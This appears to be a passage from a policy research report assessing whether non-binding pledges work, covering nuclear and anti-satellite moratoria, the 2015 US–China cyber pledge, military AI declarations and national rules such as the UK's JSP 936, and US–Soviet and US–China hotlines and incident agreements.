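On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use on or near a battlefield, from surface ships and attack submarines. Bush asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps but did not wait for an agreement. Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching steps on 5 October, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia extended them in January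 1992. These pledges involved no treaty and no inspections.

Before the announcement, the United States and the Soviet Union had kept thousands of tactical nuclear weapons with their forces for decades. By July 1992, the United States had brought home all the weapons covered by its withdrawal, and it finished dismantling its nuclear artillery shells about a decade later. Russia had moved the Soviet tactical warheads from the other republics to its own territory by mid-1992.

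It is much less clear how many warheads Russia then destroyed. Russian officials later said they had cut the stock by three-quarters. But Western estimates of the Soviet stock in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000 warheads, so the remaining quarter could be from 3,000 to about 5,500. American officials have complained since the 2000s that Russia kept some ground-launched weapons it had promised to eliminate. They could not prove this publicly because they had no agreed starting figure and no access to the storage sites.

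Both governments may have wanted to get rid of these weapons anyway. After German reunification, American nuclear artillery in Germany had lost most of its purpose. The failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 raised fears about who would control warheads scattered across a disintegrating state, and Gorbachev and Yeltsin had at least as much reason to worry as Bush. Downs and colleagues raise the same difficulty about the 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons, because nobody can say what a surviving Soviet Union would have done.

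The promises probably still sped up the withdrawals. American and Soviet diplomats took about nine years to negotiate START, while Bush acted within weeks of the coup. His announcement also gave Gorbachev a way to justify to his generals withdrawing weapons at the same time. This looks like an assurance game, in which each side preferred to withdraw once it expected the other to follow.

Part of the American commitment may not last. In late 2023, Congress ordered the development of a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines. No treaty prohibits the missile, which would partly reverse the withdrawal from the sea.

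### Nuclear test moratoria, from 1990 to 2026

The nuclear powers exploded several dozen test devices a year in the 1980s. Between 1990 and 1996, the five largest stopped. The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990 and declared a moratorium a year later. The United States followed in 1992, after Congress voted for a pause, and this also stopped the United Kingdom because it tested in Nevada. France declared a moratorium in 1992 and China in 1996. Each state pledged not to carry out nuclear explosions for as long as its moratorium lasted.

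France broke its pause in nuclear testing in September 1995 and carried out six tests in the Pacific. The tests led to riots in Tahiti, boycotts of French wine, and diplomatic protests from Australia and New Zealand. This reaction did not prevent the tests, but it hurt France's trade and diplomatic relations. France stopped testing in January 1996, earlier than planned, and then closed the site.

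India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and then declared their own moratoria. Since then only North Korea has openly tested, six times between 2006 and 2017. It announced a halt in 2018 and said in 2020 that it no longer felt bound by that commitment, but it had not tested again by early 2026.

The moratoria are an imperfect example of promises without law, because most of these states have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty has never entered into force, but signing it arguably creates a legal duty not to undermine it. The test-ban organisation also runs a worldwide network of sensors that would detect all but the smallest explosions.

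A sceptic would add that the United States gave up little by halting its tests. It had carried out more than 1,000, about half the world total, and could maintain its weapons with computer simulations and experiments that produce no nuclear chain reaction. A general halt to testing therefore preserved its advantage. This argument fits India badly, because India has tested only a few times and some Indian scientists doubted that its largest device had worked properly. India has nevertheless kept its moratorium since 1998. Nuclear supplier countries agreed to trade with India in 2008 after it repeated its promise not to test, so breaking that promise could end its access to imported fuel and reactors.

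The moratoria have come under strain. Russia withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty in 2023. In October 2025, President Trump said he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, although his energy secretary soon said they would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026, an American official accused China of a secret small test in June 2020, which China denied. The test-ban organisation said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear explosion at that time. The dispute concerns explosions so small that the sensors may miss them, which makes it hard for governments to confirm that a rival is keeping its word.

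### The moratorium on destructive anti-satellite missile tests

In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile. The test left more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track and forced the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter. In April 2022, the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of such missiles. About three dozen other states made the same commitment over the following two years, and in December 2022 the General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make it. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained.

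The pledge is narrow, since states may still build anti-satellite missiles, test them without hitting anything, or disable satellites with lasers and jamming. But violations are easy to detect because a destructive test leaves debris in orbit that many countries can track.

No state is known to have destroyed a satellite in this way between the pledge and the end of 2025. This is only weak evidence that the pledge changed what states did, because such events were already rare. China, the United States, India and Russia each destroyed one satellite with a missile in the fifteen years from 2007 to 2021. If such events had continued at random at the same average rate, there would still have been about a 37% chance of seeing none in the three years and eight months after the pledge. The end of nuclear testing is far more informative, because states went from dozens of explosions a year to almost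 none.

The states that made the promise also gave up little. The United States had shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, and it owns more satellites than anyone else, all of which debris threatens. Most of the other endorsers had no anti-satellite missile to test. Of the four states that had destroyed satellites, only the United States made the pledge. The moratorium gives diplomats a clear standard for condemning the next test, but so far nobody has challenged it.

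### The US–China pledge on commercial cyber theft, 2015

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not prohibit ordinary espionage. Stealing a jet engine design could therefore break the promise if the plans went to an airline supplier, but not if they went to the air force.

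China was the state that had to change its behaviour. American companies had complained for years about Chinese hackers, and in May 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with stealing commercial secrets. In the weeks before Xi's visit, the Obama administration signalled that it was preparing sanctions.

The security company FireEye, which tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China or in China's interests, reported in June 2016 that they were breaking into far fewer networks. But the decline had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Von Stein found the same pattern in the monetary data, where behaviour changed before the signature.

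The timing has several possible explanations. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which would have reduced hacking by officers for private profit. The work may also have moved from the army to civilian intelligence officers, who were better at hiding it, in which case part of the decline was only in detected hacking. Or the threat of punishment may have caused both the decline and the pledge. This explanation is at least as good as the others, because prosecutors had acted in May 2014, shortly before the decline began.

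The improvement didn't last. By late 2018, with the two countries in a trade war, American officials were openly accusing China of breaking the agreement, and prosecutors had charged two men with stealing business secrets for Chinese intelligence. China denied the allegations. Beijing had feared sanctions in 2015 because it had a wider relationship to protect, but it had less to lose once tariffs were imposed anyway.

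### When such pledges held

| Pledge | Is a breach clearly defined? | Can outsiders see one? | Main cost of a breach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear initiatives, 1991 | Yes for withdrawals and for weapons that a state promised to eliminate entirely | Withdrawals partly; destruction of warheads hardly at all | The other side might stop its own reductions | Withdrawals carried out; Russian reductions disputed |
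| Nuclear test moratoria | Yes, apart from disputes about very small explosions | Yes, except the smallest | Protests, sanctions and tests by rivals | Largely held since 1998, except by North Korea |
| Anti-satellite missile tests | Yes | Yes | Condemnation, and debris that endangers one's own satellites | Held so far, with little temptation to break it |
| Commercial cyber theft | No; depends on the purpose of the theft | Seldom with proof that can be published | US sanctions | Some improvement, then renewed accusations |

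Four cases can't establish a general law, and the promises differed as much in how hard they were to keep as in their wording. Still, embarrassment alone did not clearly make a government give up something valuable for long in any of these cases. The moratoria on nuclear testing come closest, but a sensor network, a signed treaty and the prospect of sanctions or rival tests also supported them.

Pledges held best when a breach was obvious. A government cannot plausibly claim to have kept its word after exploding a bomb or destroying a satellite, but one accused of stealing trade secrets can deny the theft, its purpose or its own involvement. In the 1991 initiatives, some parts of a single pledge were easier to observe than others, and the disputes have been about the warheads that nobody else could count.

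States were also more likely to keep a promise when each wanted to keep it as long as the other did. Bush and Gorbachev both withdrew weapons they had come to see as a danger to their own countries. China had no comparable interest in ending commercial theft, since American hackers were not stealing designs for American companies on a similar scale. China's restraint depended on what the United States would do in return, and weakened when that changed.

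Like the cyber pledge, most commitments on military AI are hard for outsiders to verify because they concern software and procedures inside a ministry. Their wording is often even looser than the pledge's, and no equivalent of a seismic signal would show whether a state had done "appropriate" testing. The promise that a person will decide on nuclear use resembles the withdrawals of 1991 in that most of the governments concerned would want to keep it for their own safety, but outsiders could not observe whether they did.

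## Have the declarations changed how armed forces use AI?

There is little public evidence that the declarations have changed how armed forces use AI. Several endorsing states have written rules on military AI since 2023, but officials mostly attribute them to earlier national principles, gaps in domestic law or competition with rivals. The United States, which wrote the Political Declaration, has since adopted a strategy that moves away from it. Some effects may be hidden, because ministries seldom publish their reasons for a rule, and even less about whether their forces follow it.

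### What would count as evidence

A declaration has changed a state's behaviour if the state adopts a policy or practice only because it endorsed the declaration. It is usually easy to find out when a state adopted a policy, but not why. An air force's order for winter trials of its drone detector would be good evidence if it cited the Political Declaration's measure on testing. A testing rule that only used similar wording would be much weaker evidence, because the state might have copied NATO's principles or followed ordinary engineering practice.

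It is even harder to know what a government would have done without the declaration, because governments tend to endorse what they already plan to do. The most informative cases are endorsing states that had no policy on military AI in 2023 or that later had a strong reason to break their promise.

A declaration could also work by preventing a change. A ministry rushing to field new weapons might keep a testing rule it would otherwise have dropped, and outsiders would see no change.

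### The United Kingdom's rules on dependable AI

The United Kingdom had joined the Political Declaration by mid-November 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *46 Countries Including South Korea and the US Urge Responsible Use*. By May 2024, the Ministry of Defence had detailed rules on AI in force internally, according to its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). It published them in November 2024 in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936.

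JSP 936 is far more demanding than the Declaration. It has 209 numbered paragraphs, and staff have no choice where one uses "must". For the drone detector, engineers would have to keep the data for training, testing and final verification separate. They would also have to define the conditions in which the detector works, show that it behaves safely outside them, and repeat tests after an update. If assessors rated its ethical risk as severe or critical, the project would need approval from one of the ministry's two most senior civil servants or, in exceptional cases, a minister. If the detector went outside acceptable bounds in service, its users would have to withdraw it until a review, which the Declaration does not require.

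The rules still leave teams a lot of discretion. Teams can adapt requirements they cannot meet, provided they assess and manage the extra risk. The cover note describes JSP 936 as an "aiming point or ideal end state". Staff must monitor a system's performance "at an appropriate rate", which JSP 936 does not define. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use. It also finds that the ministry still buys AI through a process designed for physical equipment.

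The evidence suggests that JSP 936 did not come from the Declaration, although the dates are consistent with the Declaration having had an effect. JSP 936 puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry published in 2022, before the Hague summit, and it never mentions the Political Declaration or REAIM. The panel's minutes likewise describe JSP 936 as a step in "operationalising our ethical principles". Its passages on international norms discuss promoting the British approach abroad, so Britain may have influenced the declarations more than the reverse. The endorsement could have sped up the work, but these documents contain no evidence that it did.

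The Ministry of Defence has carried out at least part of JSP 936. Its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations that have each named a senior officer for responsible AI, including AWE, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, and the agency that buys its submarines. More than half of the ministry's organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry described its implementation as at "a formative stage", with gaps in skills, data management and governance. This is a self-assessment based on statements from the responsible officers, though admitting to gaps makes it more believable. Burges Salmon, a law firm, describes further guidance on how the ministry expects suppliers to design AI and provide evidence that it is dependable.

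In 2026 the emphasis shifted to speed. In January the ministry named 26 companies for a four-year programme of targeting and decision support, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. In June the prime minister announced a taskforce to get AI to the forces faster, with "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls", according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. The announcement does not list the controls, so it is unclear whether they include the approvals in JSP 936. By 2 December the taskforce was leading work to integrate AI across the ministry's systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*.

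The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. Searches found no later edition. In October 2026, Cole and Wilkinson still called for mandatory testing and more openness about implementation in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*.

One British project could directly affect nuclear risk. In September 2026 the government invited companies to train software for drone swarms on Ukrainian battlefield data. The Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms* mentions "hunting submarines in the North Atlantic" as a possible task and says the swarms could keep working when communications are poor. Such a swarm would closely resemble the uncrewed boat that follows a missile submarine after losing its radio link. The ministry promises "appropriate human involvement", which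 would be difficult to provide with the link down. JSP 936 requires developers to show safe behaviour outside the intended conditions, and this requirement would be much more useful here if testers treated the approach of a missile submarine as one of those conditions.

### South Korea and Australia

South Korea is a better test of the declarations' effect than Britain, because it had no law on defence AI in 2023. It also hosted the Seoul summit and told the Political Declaration's 2024 plenary how it was carrying out the measures.

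In July 2025 about 30 experts from the defence ministry, the armed forces, research institutes and companies formed a working group on standards and quality management for defence AI, according to Financial News (2025). A national AI action plan came out on 15 December 2025 (Choi, 2026). In late January 2026 two members of parliament, one from each main party, introduced a defence AI bill.

According to ZDNet Korea's *유용원·부승찬 의원 '국방인공지능법' 대표발의…미래 전장 핵심 'AI 기술 우위' 확보*, South Korea's defence AI bill would guarantee human intervention where an automated decision might seriously harm someone's life or body. It would also require the defence minister to produce a plan every three years, give the ministry a safety institute for defence AI, and allow faster purchasing of urgent or innovative systems. In September 2026, 오 (2026) reported in *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다* that a parliamentary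 committee was still reviewing the bill.

The clause on human intervention resembles the Seoul Blueprint, but the sponsors gave a domestic reason for the bill: South Korea's general AI law exempts certain systems used only for defence or national security, so these needed a separate law. The sponsors also wanted to secure a technological advantage, and the working group's stated aims were international standards and the competitiveness of the country's arms industry. The summits may still have influenced the bill. If South Korea had never hosted one, its parliament might have covered the exempted systems without mentioning human intervention, though many civilian AI laws contain similar clauses.

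Critics doubt that the clause would do much. OhmyNews' *누구를 위한 '국방인공지능기본법'인가*, by writers from a civic group, objects that the bill does not explain how to ensure human intervention, contains no operating principles and bans no uses. The declarations have much the same weaknesses, so if they did influence the bill, it may have taken its vagueness from them as well as the principle.

Australia issued a Defence AI Policy in March 2026, about 18 months after it endorsed the Seoul Blueprint. *International Guidelines for Military AI* records the endorsement. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, lists the policy's three requirements as lawfulness, values-based principles and proportionate controls. It cites an analysis that found little in the policy on implementation, and warns that commanders still lack an operational standard for approving targets quickly.

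The lawfulness requirement includes legal reviews of new weapons, which Australia already had to carry out under Article 36 of a 1977 treaty, so it is not evidence that the declarations had an effect. The declarations might have influenced the other two requirements, but Australian government scientists had already published a method for ethical military AI in 2021, so the timing alone cannot establish that influence.

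### The United States since 2025

The change of administration in 2025 tested the Declaration in the United States, because the new government wanted to move faster on military AI and had no attachment to its predecessor's promises.

The new policy began with an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2025 to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, quotes the order in its strategy of 9 January 2026 and applies it to military AI. The strategy was one of three memoranda issued that day. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes them as setting an AI-first agenda at "wartime speed".

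According to Defense One, the strategy orders staff to remove "blockers", including responsible AI and ethical considerations. It also bans models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less objective. A senior official must put standard language permitting "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services.

The contract language conflicts more directly with the Declaration than the rhetoric does. Under the Declaration, a military AI system should have "explicit, well-defined uses". The department could still define each system's uses internally and test it for them. But a supplier that has agreed to any lawful use cannot object when an office starts using a report-writing program to rank targets. The strategy shows that a government could publicly turn away from the spirit of the Declaration without any visible penalty from the other endorsing states. It does not establish that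 American testing has become worse, and officials may still follow many of the older rules.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the department clashed with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over who may set limits on military use. Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models for autonomous killing, according to ZDNet Korea's *[유미's 픽] "살인병기 코딩 거부"…美 덮친 윤리 논쟁, 韓 '국방AI법'으로 틈새 뚫을까*. The department objected and in early March designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger the forces that rely on them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the designation political retaliation.

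OpenAI then signed a contract to supply AI for the department's classified networks. OpenAI's head of hardware announced her resignation on 7 March, and about 1,000 employees of American technology companies signed a protest against military uses of AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that governments, not companies, should decide how armed forces use AI. His argument is serious because voters can remove a government but have no say over a company's terms of service. The argument for letting companies set limits is that a supplier knows its product's weaknesses and may see a danger before the law addresses it.

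In ZDNet Korea's March 2026 account of the dispute, Anthropic relied on its own policy and the department relied on its power as a customer. Neither relied on the Political Declaration. A company can enforce a limit by withholding its product only while the customer cannot easily buy something similar elsewhere. The other states that endorsed the declaration had no contract with either side and nothing to withhold.

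The limit was also narrow, like the nuclear pledges. APC's *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop* reports, citing an NBC investigation, that Claude had a role in supporting American and Israeli attacks on Iran. A ban on autonomous killing does not rule out such support if people formally approve each strike.

### Conduct in war

Cole and Wilkinson summarise several reports of AI in recent wars. The table adds each state's position on the declarations.

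| State | Position on the declarations | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Endorsed the Political Declaration and the texts from The Hague and Seoul, but not A Coruña | Choosing targets in Iran, 2026 |
| Israel | Did not endorse the A Coruña text | The Lavender targeting system in Gaza; choosing targets in Iran, 2026 |
| Russia | Did not endorse the Political Declaration or the A Coruña text | A fully autonomous drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians, July 2026 |
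| Ukraine | Took part in the Political Declaration's 2024 plenary | Drone images collected to train software that recognises military targets |

The Russian case is reportedly the first documented in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians without human involvement. Human rights organisations and a UN commission accuse Israel of knowingly causing thousands of civilian deaths in Gaza, partly through its reported use of Lavender. Israel denies the allegations. OhmyNews writes that approving a target in Gaza took only 20 seconds after it was identified.

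The most troubling American case is the bombing of a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Cole and Wilkinson report allegations that an algorithm picked the target using outdated data and that the people overseeing it missed the error. A UN fact-finding mission has found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike may have been a war crime.

If the allegations are correct, the Declaration's measures on data, testing and automation bias should help prevent this kind of failure. An officer trained to question the software might have asked for a recent photograph. But one failure does not prove that the measures had no effect. American crews may have caught other errors because of their training, and nobody outside the armed forces knows how many.

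The United States and Israel both used AI for targeting in the same war, although only the United States had promoted a declaration on military AI. This suggests that endorsing a declaration made no obvious difference to whether armed forces use AI this way, though it may have affected how carefully they do so. To find out, researchers would need to know how long officers in each force spent on each target, what evidence they saw and how often they rejected the software's choice.

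The criticism described here is based on law rather than on the declarations. APC's statement of 17 June 2026, which many organisations signed, invokes humanitarian law, human rights law and the responsibilities of companies. The UN mission wrote of a possible war crime. Critics have good reason to prefer law, since breaking it is a graver charge than failing to take appropriate care. Some government may have cited the declarations to praise or blame these strikes without attracting attention. But if endorsing states never cite them, even after a disputed strike on a school, breaking such a promise must do very little damage to a state's reputation.

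APC's signatories also reject the approach the declarations depend on. They write that no technical or procedural fix can currently prevent the harm, and they call on companies and states to stop supplying AI for choosing and attacking targets. Better testing would not satisfy them, so they would have little reason to cite the declarations' call for it.

In *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, the campaign group Drone Wars UK quotes a description of a planned British network in which AI would rank targets and allocate weapons to them, "supervised by clever people". Britain has endorsed every REAIM text for which its position is known, so this network will be a fairer test of the declarations than the American strikes. The network's designers can still decide how much time and information its supervisors will get.

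### NATO's principles and the companies

NATO's principles date from 2021, so the later declarations cannot have caused them. It is easier to trace how NATO's principles connect to national rules than how the declarations do. In JSP 936, British officials describe their principles as closely aligned with NATO's. They also support a NATO review board that is developing a certification standard for responsible AI, and they expect to use its results in later editions of their rules. Unlike most endorsing states, alliance members have a practical reason to coordinate their rules, because a British commander who receives a list of targets from an ally's software needs to know how the ally tested the software.

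Under JSP 936, the responsible senior officer must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before British forces use it. This rule could matter a lot because Britain announced an AI partnership with the United States in September 2026. An officer might have to decide whether to accept American software bought under the new strategy. If Britain asked for more testing, it would do so because of a binding national rule and the need to work with an ally, and the declarations would be at most a minor influence.

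For companies, the clearest product of the summits is UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026), a voluntary guideline published a week before the A Coruña meeting and launched there. Its link to REAIM is therefore much more direct than that of any of the national rules. Addressing companies is sensible because, as Khotcholava points out in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (2026), they make many of the important choices long before a system reaches an army.

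If a company altered its testing or refused a contract and gave the framework as its reason, that would be evidence that the published guideline had changed what companies do. Company limits also have older origins. Google employees protested against Project Maven in 2018, five years before the first REAIM summit, and Anthropic's refusal followed its own policy. The treatment of Anthropic may make other suppliers less willing to set limits that a large customer dislikes.

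Companies are more likely to follow such a guideline if defence ministries write it into their contracts. JSP 936 already does something similar, and a supplier that ignores its requirements can lose the sale. British officials must require AI suppliers to demonstrate their competence and to justify confidence in products that contain other companies' software. Officials must also have documented assurance of where the training data came from.

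### Attempts to measure implementation

We have found no study that compares endorsing states before and after endorsement with similar states that did not endorse, though one may exist. SIPRI (2026) has examined military purchasing in connection with commitments on responsible AI. Purchasing is a good place to look for changes because contracts have dates and written requirements.

PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* describes a paper that comes closer to testing practice. The paper reportedly found eight areas of difficulty in applying the British rules, including managing evidence and how people work with AI. The description appears to be an automated summary, so it is weak evidence for the details. The paper also concerns JSP 936, which Britain could follow perfectly without the declarations having had any effect.

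An invented example shows how a comparison could work. Suppose 15 of 45 endorsing states had a policy on military AI before endorsing and 30 had one three years later, an increase of 33 percentage points. Among 45 similar states that never endorsed, the number with a policy rose from 5 to 14, or 20 points. The difference of about 13 points would suggest that endorsement led to six of the 15 new policies. The true number might be lower, because governments that endorse may have been more interested in the subject to begin with.

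Researchers could probably count published policies with some effort, but would struggle to learn why officials wrote them, which would require drafts, ministerial papers or interviews with the people involved. Information about how armed forces use AI in practice is scarcer still. Ministries would need to disclose how many projects their reviewers delayed, changed or refused, how systems performed in tests, and how often users reported errors. Much of this is understandably secret, because an enemy could exploit a list of a detector's failures. Yearly totals would reveal far less, and the British ministry could compile some of them from the annual assurance statements it already collects.

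## How well have hotlines and incident agreements worked?

Hotlines and incident agreements have worked fairly well between the United States and Russia, unevenly between India and Pakistan, and poorly between the United States and China. They have seldom settled a dispute, but they have brought more modest benefits, such as fewer dangerous encounters at sea, advance warning of missile tests, and a ceasefire that two armies arranged in an afternoon.

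Hotlines and incident agreements can fail in four ways. The agreement may not cover what has happened, the message may not reach the people who need it, the other side may refuse to answer, or one side may not believe what it hears.

### The leaders' hotline, 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had to use ordinary diplomatic channels, which sometimes delayed their messages by many hours. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes Kennedy's advisers speculating about Moscow's intentions after receiving contradictory letters. Two months later, the United States proposed a direct link between the two capitals. The governments signed an agreement in June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August.

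The hotline began as a pair of linked teletype machines, so the leaders exchanged written messages. The two governments later added satellite links, fax machines and, in 2008, email. Technicians have tested the system every hour since 1963, according to *In Case of Emergency*, an article on the line's fiftieth anniversary.

US and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in an international crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when they backed opposite sides. They exchanged 20 messages. President Johnson tried to convince the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the United States also wanted Israel to stop. Kosygin replied that Johnson's information about an Israeli halt in Syria was wrong, and warned that Soviet military action might lead to a clash and "a grave catastrophe". Johnson then ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The crisis eased soon afterwards, partly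 because Israel had captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

The hotline worked technically in 1967, but at the worst moment it carried a threat. Leaders have also deliberately used it to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger wrote that he sent a message to Moscow during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure", and President Carter said he used the hotline to send his toughest message, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Miller calls the hotline a conduit and compares it to an insurance policy. A clear threat can still be safer than silence, because the other side knows what the sender objects to.

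Desmond Ball, an expert on nuclear command, warned in 1991 that the hotline would not survive a large nuclear exchange, so leaders might lose it when they most needed to end a war.

Other governments have copied the idea, and at least 17 pairs had set up hotlines by 2024. *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy*, a paper from the Dutch institute Clingendael, argues that governments increasingly value hotlines more for prestige than for use in a crisis. The 2015 line between the United States and India supports this, since the two countries are partners and neither expects a nuclear crisis with the other. The argument fits the India-Pakistan military line much less well, because officers use that line often.

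### The Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972

In the 1960s the Soviet Union built a large ocean-going navy, and its ships began to meet American ones often. The crews harassed each other by bumping hulls, shining lights at the other ship's bridge and pretending to attack. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed while making dangerously low passes over the aircraft carrier USS Essex off Norway. The United States had already proposed talks that spring, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. The two navies' leaders signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

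FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, lists the agreement's main rules:

- Ships must avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and use recognised international signals when they manoeuvre close together.
- Ships that are watching the other navy must keep a safe distance.
- Crews must not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or light up their bridges.
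- Pilots must approach with great caution, and must not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.
- Ships must tell the other side's vessels when submarines are exercising nearby.
- Each side should normally give three to five days' notice of any action that could endanger ships or aircraft.

The navies exchange information on incidents through naval attachés, the officers who represent them in each other's capitals. They also meet annually to review the past year. In 1973, after the first meeting, the governments added a protocol banning simulated attacks on non-military ships.

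The agreement sets no minimum distances. The Soviet Union wanted fixed limits, but the US Navy insisted on general rules of conduct, and Moscow gave way. The general wording made agreement possible, but it leaves room for argument about what counts as safe. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* describes a Russian attack aircraft that flew within 200 yards of the USS Porter in February 2017, at 300 feet and more than 500 knots. The article suggests that fixed distances might now be practical, because radar and satellite navigation can measure them easily.

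### The annual review in a bad year

In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the USS Harlan County was watching Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The United States counted eight Soviet violations of the agreement that month. American naval officials protested to the Soviet attaché in Washington, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review due in Moscow in May.

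A Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, objected that postponing the review could let the Soviet Union claim the United States had breached the agreement, and that the review existed to deal with violations. He won the argument, according to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022). The American delegation went to Moscow, raised the Harlan County incidents and refused the more lavish entertainment. The Soviet officers pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

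The reviews continued through the early 1980s, when US-Soviet relations were very poor, and both navies saw visible results. In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when the Americans complained about a pattern of harassment, "those practices stopped". The US Navy changed its own procedures after the Soviet side complained about how American aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

Having naval officers run the meetings probably helped. They knew what a ship could safely do, and they could discuss a near-collision without first resolving their governments' dispute over Afghanistan. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, suggest that this navy-to-navy arrangement partly shielded the agreement from politics. They report that the reviews have taken place every year except 1994, 2004 and 2014. The U.S. Navy also lists 2020 as an exception, because the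 pandemic prevented a meeting.

### The number of incidents before and after

Incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years after the agreement took effect, according to Pedrozo (2012). Searches found no other count covering the periods before and after the agreement.

The agreement may not be the only cause of the fall in incidents. American forces were leaving Vietnam, so the two navies had fewer reasons to operate close together there, and relations between the governments had improved. But relations worsened again after 1979, and in 1985 Lehman still said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. His judgement carries some weight because he was expanding the US Navy to confront the Soviet fleet and had little reason to flatter Moscow.

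The agreement did not prevent deliberate confrontations when one side cared enough about the outcome. After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in September 1983, the Soviet Navy tried to interfere with American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). In 1988 Soviet vessels bumped US warships that were exercising a disputed right to pass through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea. The agreement's rules for the high seas did not settle that dispute.

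### Risk reduction centres and notice of launches

A leaders' hotline is a poor way to send routine information, because a president's message is alarming in itself. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, where translators and experts exchange the notices that arms agreements require.

Under an agreement of May 1988, each side must use the centres to give at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. If the US Navy plans a test in the Pacific, for example, the Washington centre tells the Moscow centre the planned date, the general launch area and the coordinates where the warheads should land. The notice stays valid for four days, so a short delay for bad weather needs no new message. If Moscow passes the details to its warning crews, they can match the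 launch and its heading to the notice. They can also tell that a launch from somewhere else is not part of the test.

Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption of these launch notices since the agreement took effect. Russia stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in 2023, but said it was still sending the notices. It also warned the United States before firing its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in November 2024. New START expired in February 2026, but the launch agreement remains in force. Most information about compliance is confidential, so the main evidence is that neither side has complained. The two governments accuse each other of breaking other arms agreements, so they would probably have mentioned violations of this one.

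More ambitious schemes failed. In 2000 the two governments agreed to build a centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share warning data around the clock. They also agreed to notify each other of shorter-range missile launches and space launches. The plans stalled over funding, liability, taxes and American missile defences. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last longer than broad and intrusive ones.

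India and Pakistan made their own agreement in October 2005. Each must notify the other, through diplomats, at least 72 hours before the start of a five-day period in which it plans to test a surface-to-surface ballistic missile. Test missiles must not fly within 40 kilometres of the border or land within 75 kilometres of it. Each side has complained that the other failed to announce some launches. The agreement also permits several launches in one period, so a country could in theory hide an attack among its tests.

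### The US–China military channels

In 1998 the United States and China set up a presidential hotline and signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which requires yearly talks on safety at sea but contains no rules for ships or aircraft. China refused to copy the US–Soviet agreement because it thought this would imply hostility between China and the United States.

The American and Chinese defence ministries added a telephone link in 2008. An official in one capital requests a call between senior leaders, and the other side has 48 hours or more to respond, though the call can take place immediately. The link has sometimes worked. American officers made several successful calls in 2018, and China requested one for the first time in 2019.

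In 2014 and 2015 the US and Chinese militaries also agreed non-binding rules for encounters at sea and in the air, which closely resemble the US–Soviet ones. But China refused to apply them in parts of the South China Sea where it claims sovereignty. Dangerous encounters are most likely in those waters, so the exception removed much of the rules' value.

China also suspends contacts to show displeasure. It cut off all military talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and allowed senior contacts again only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

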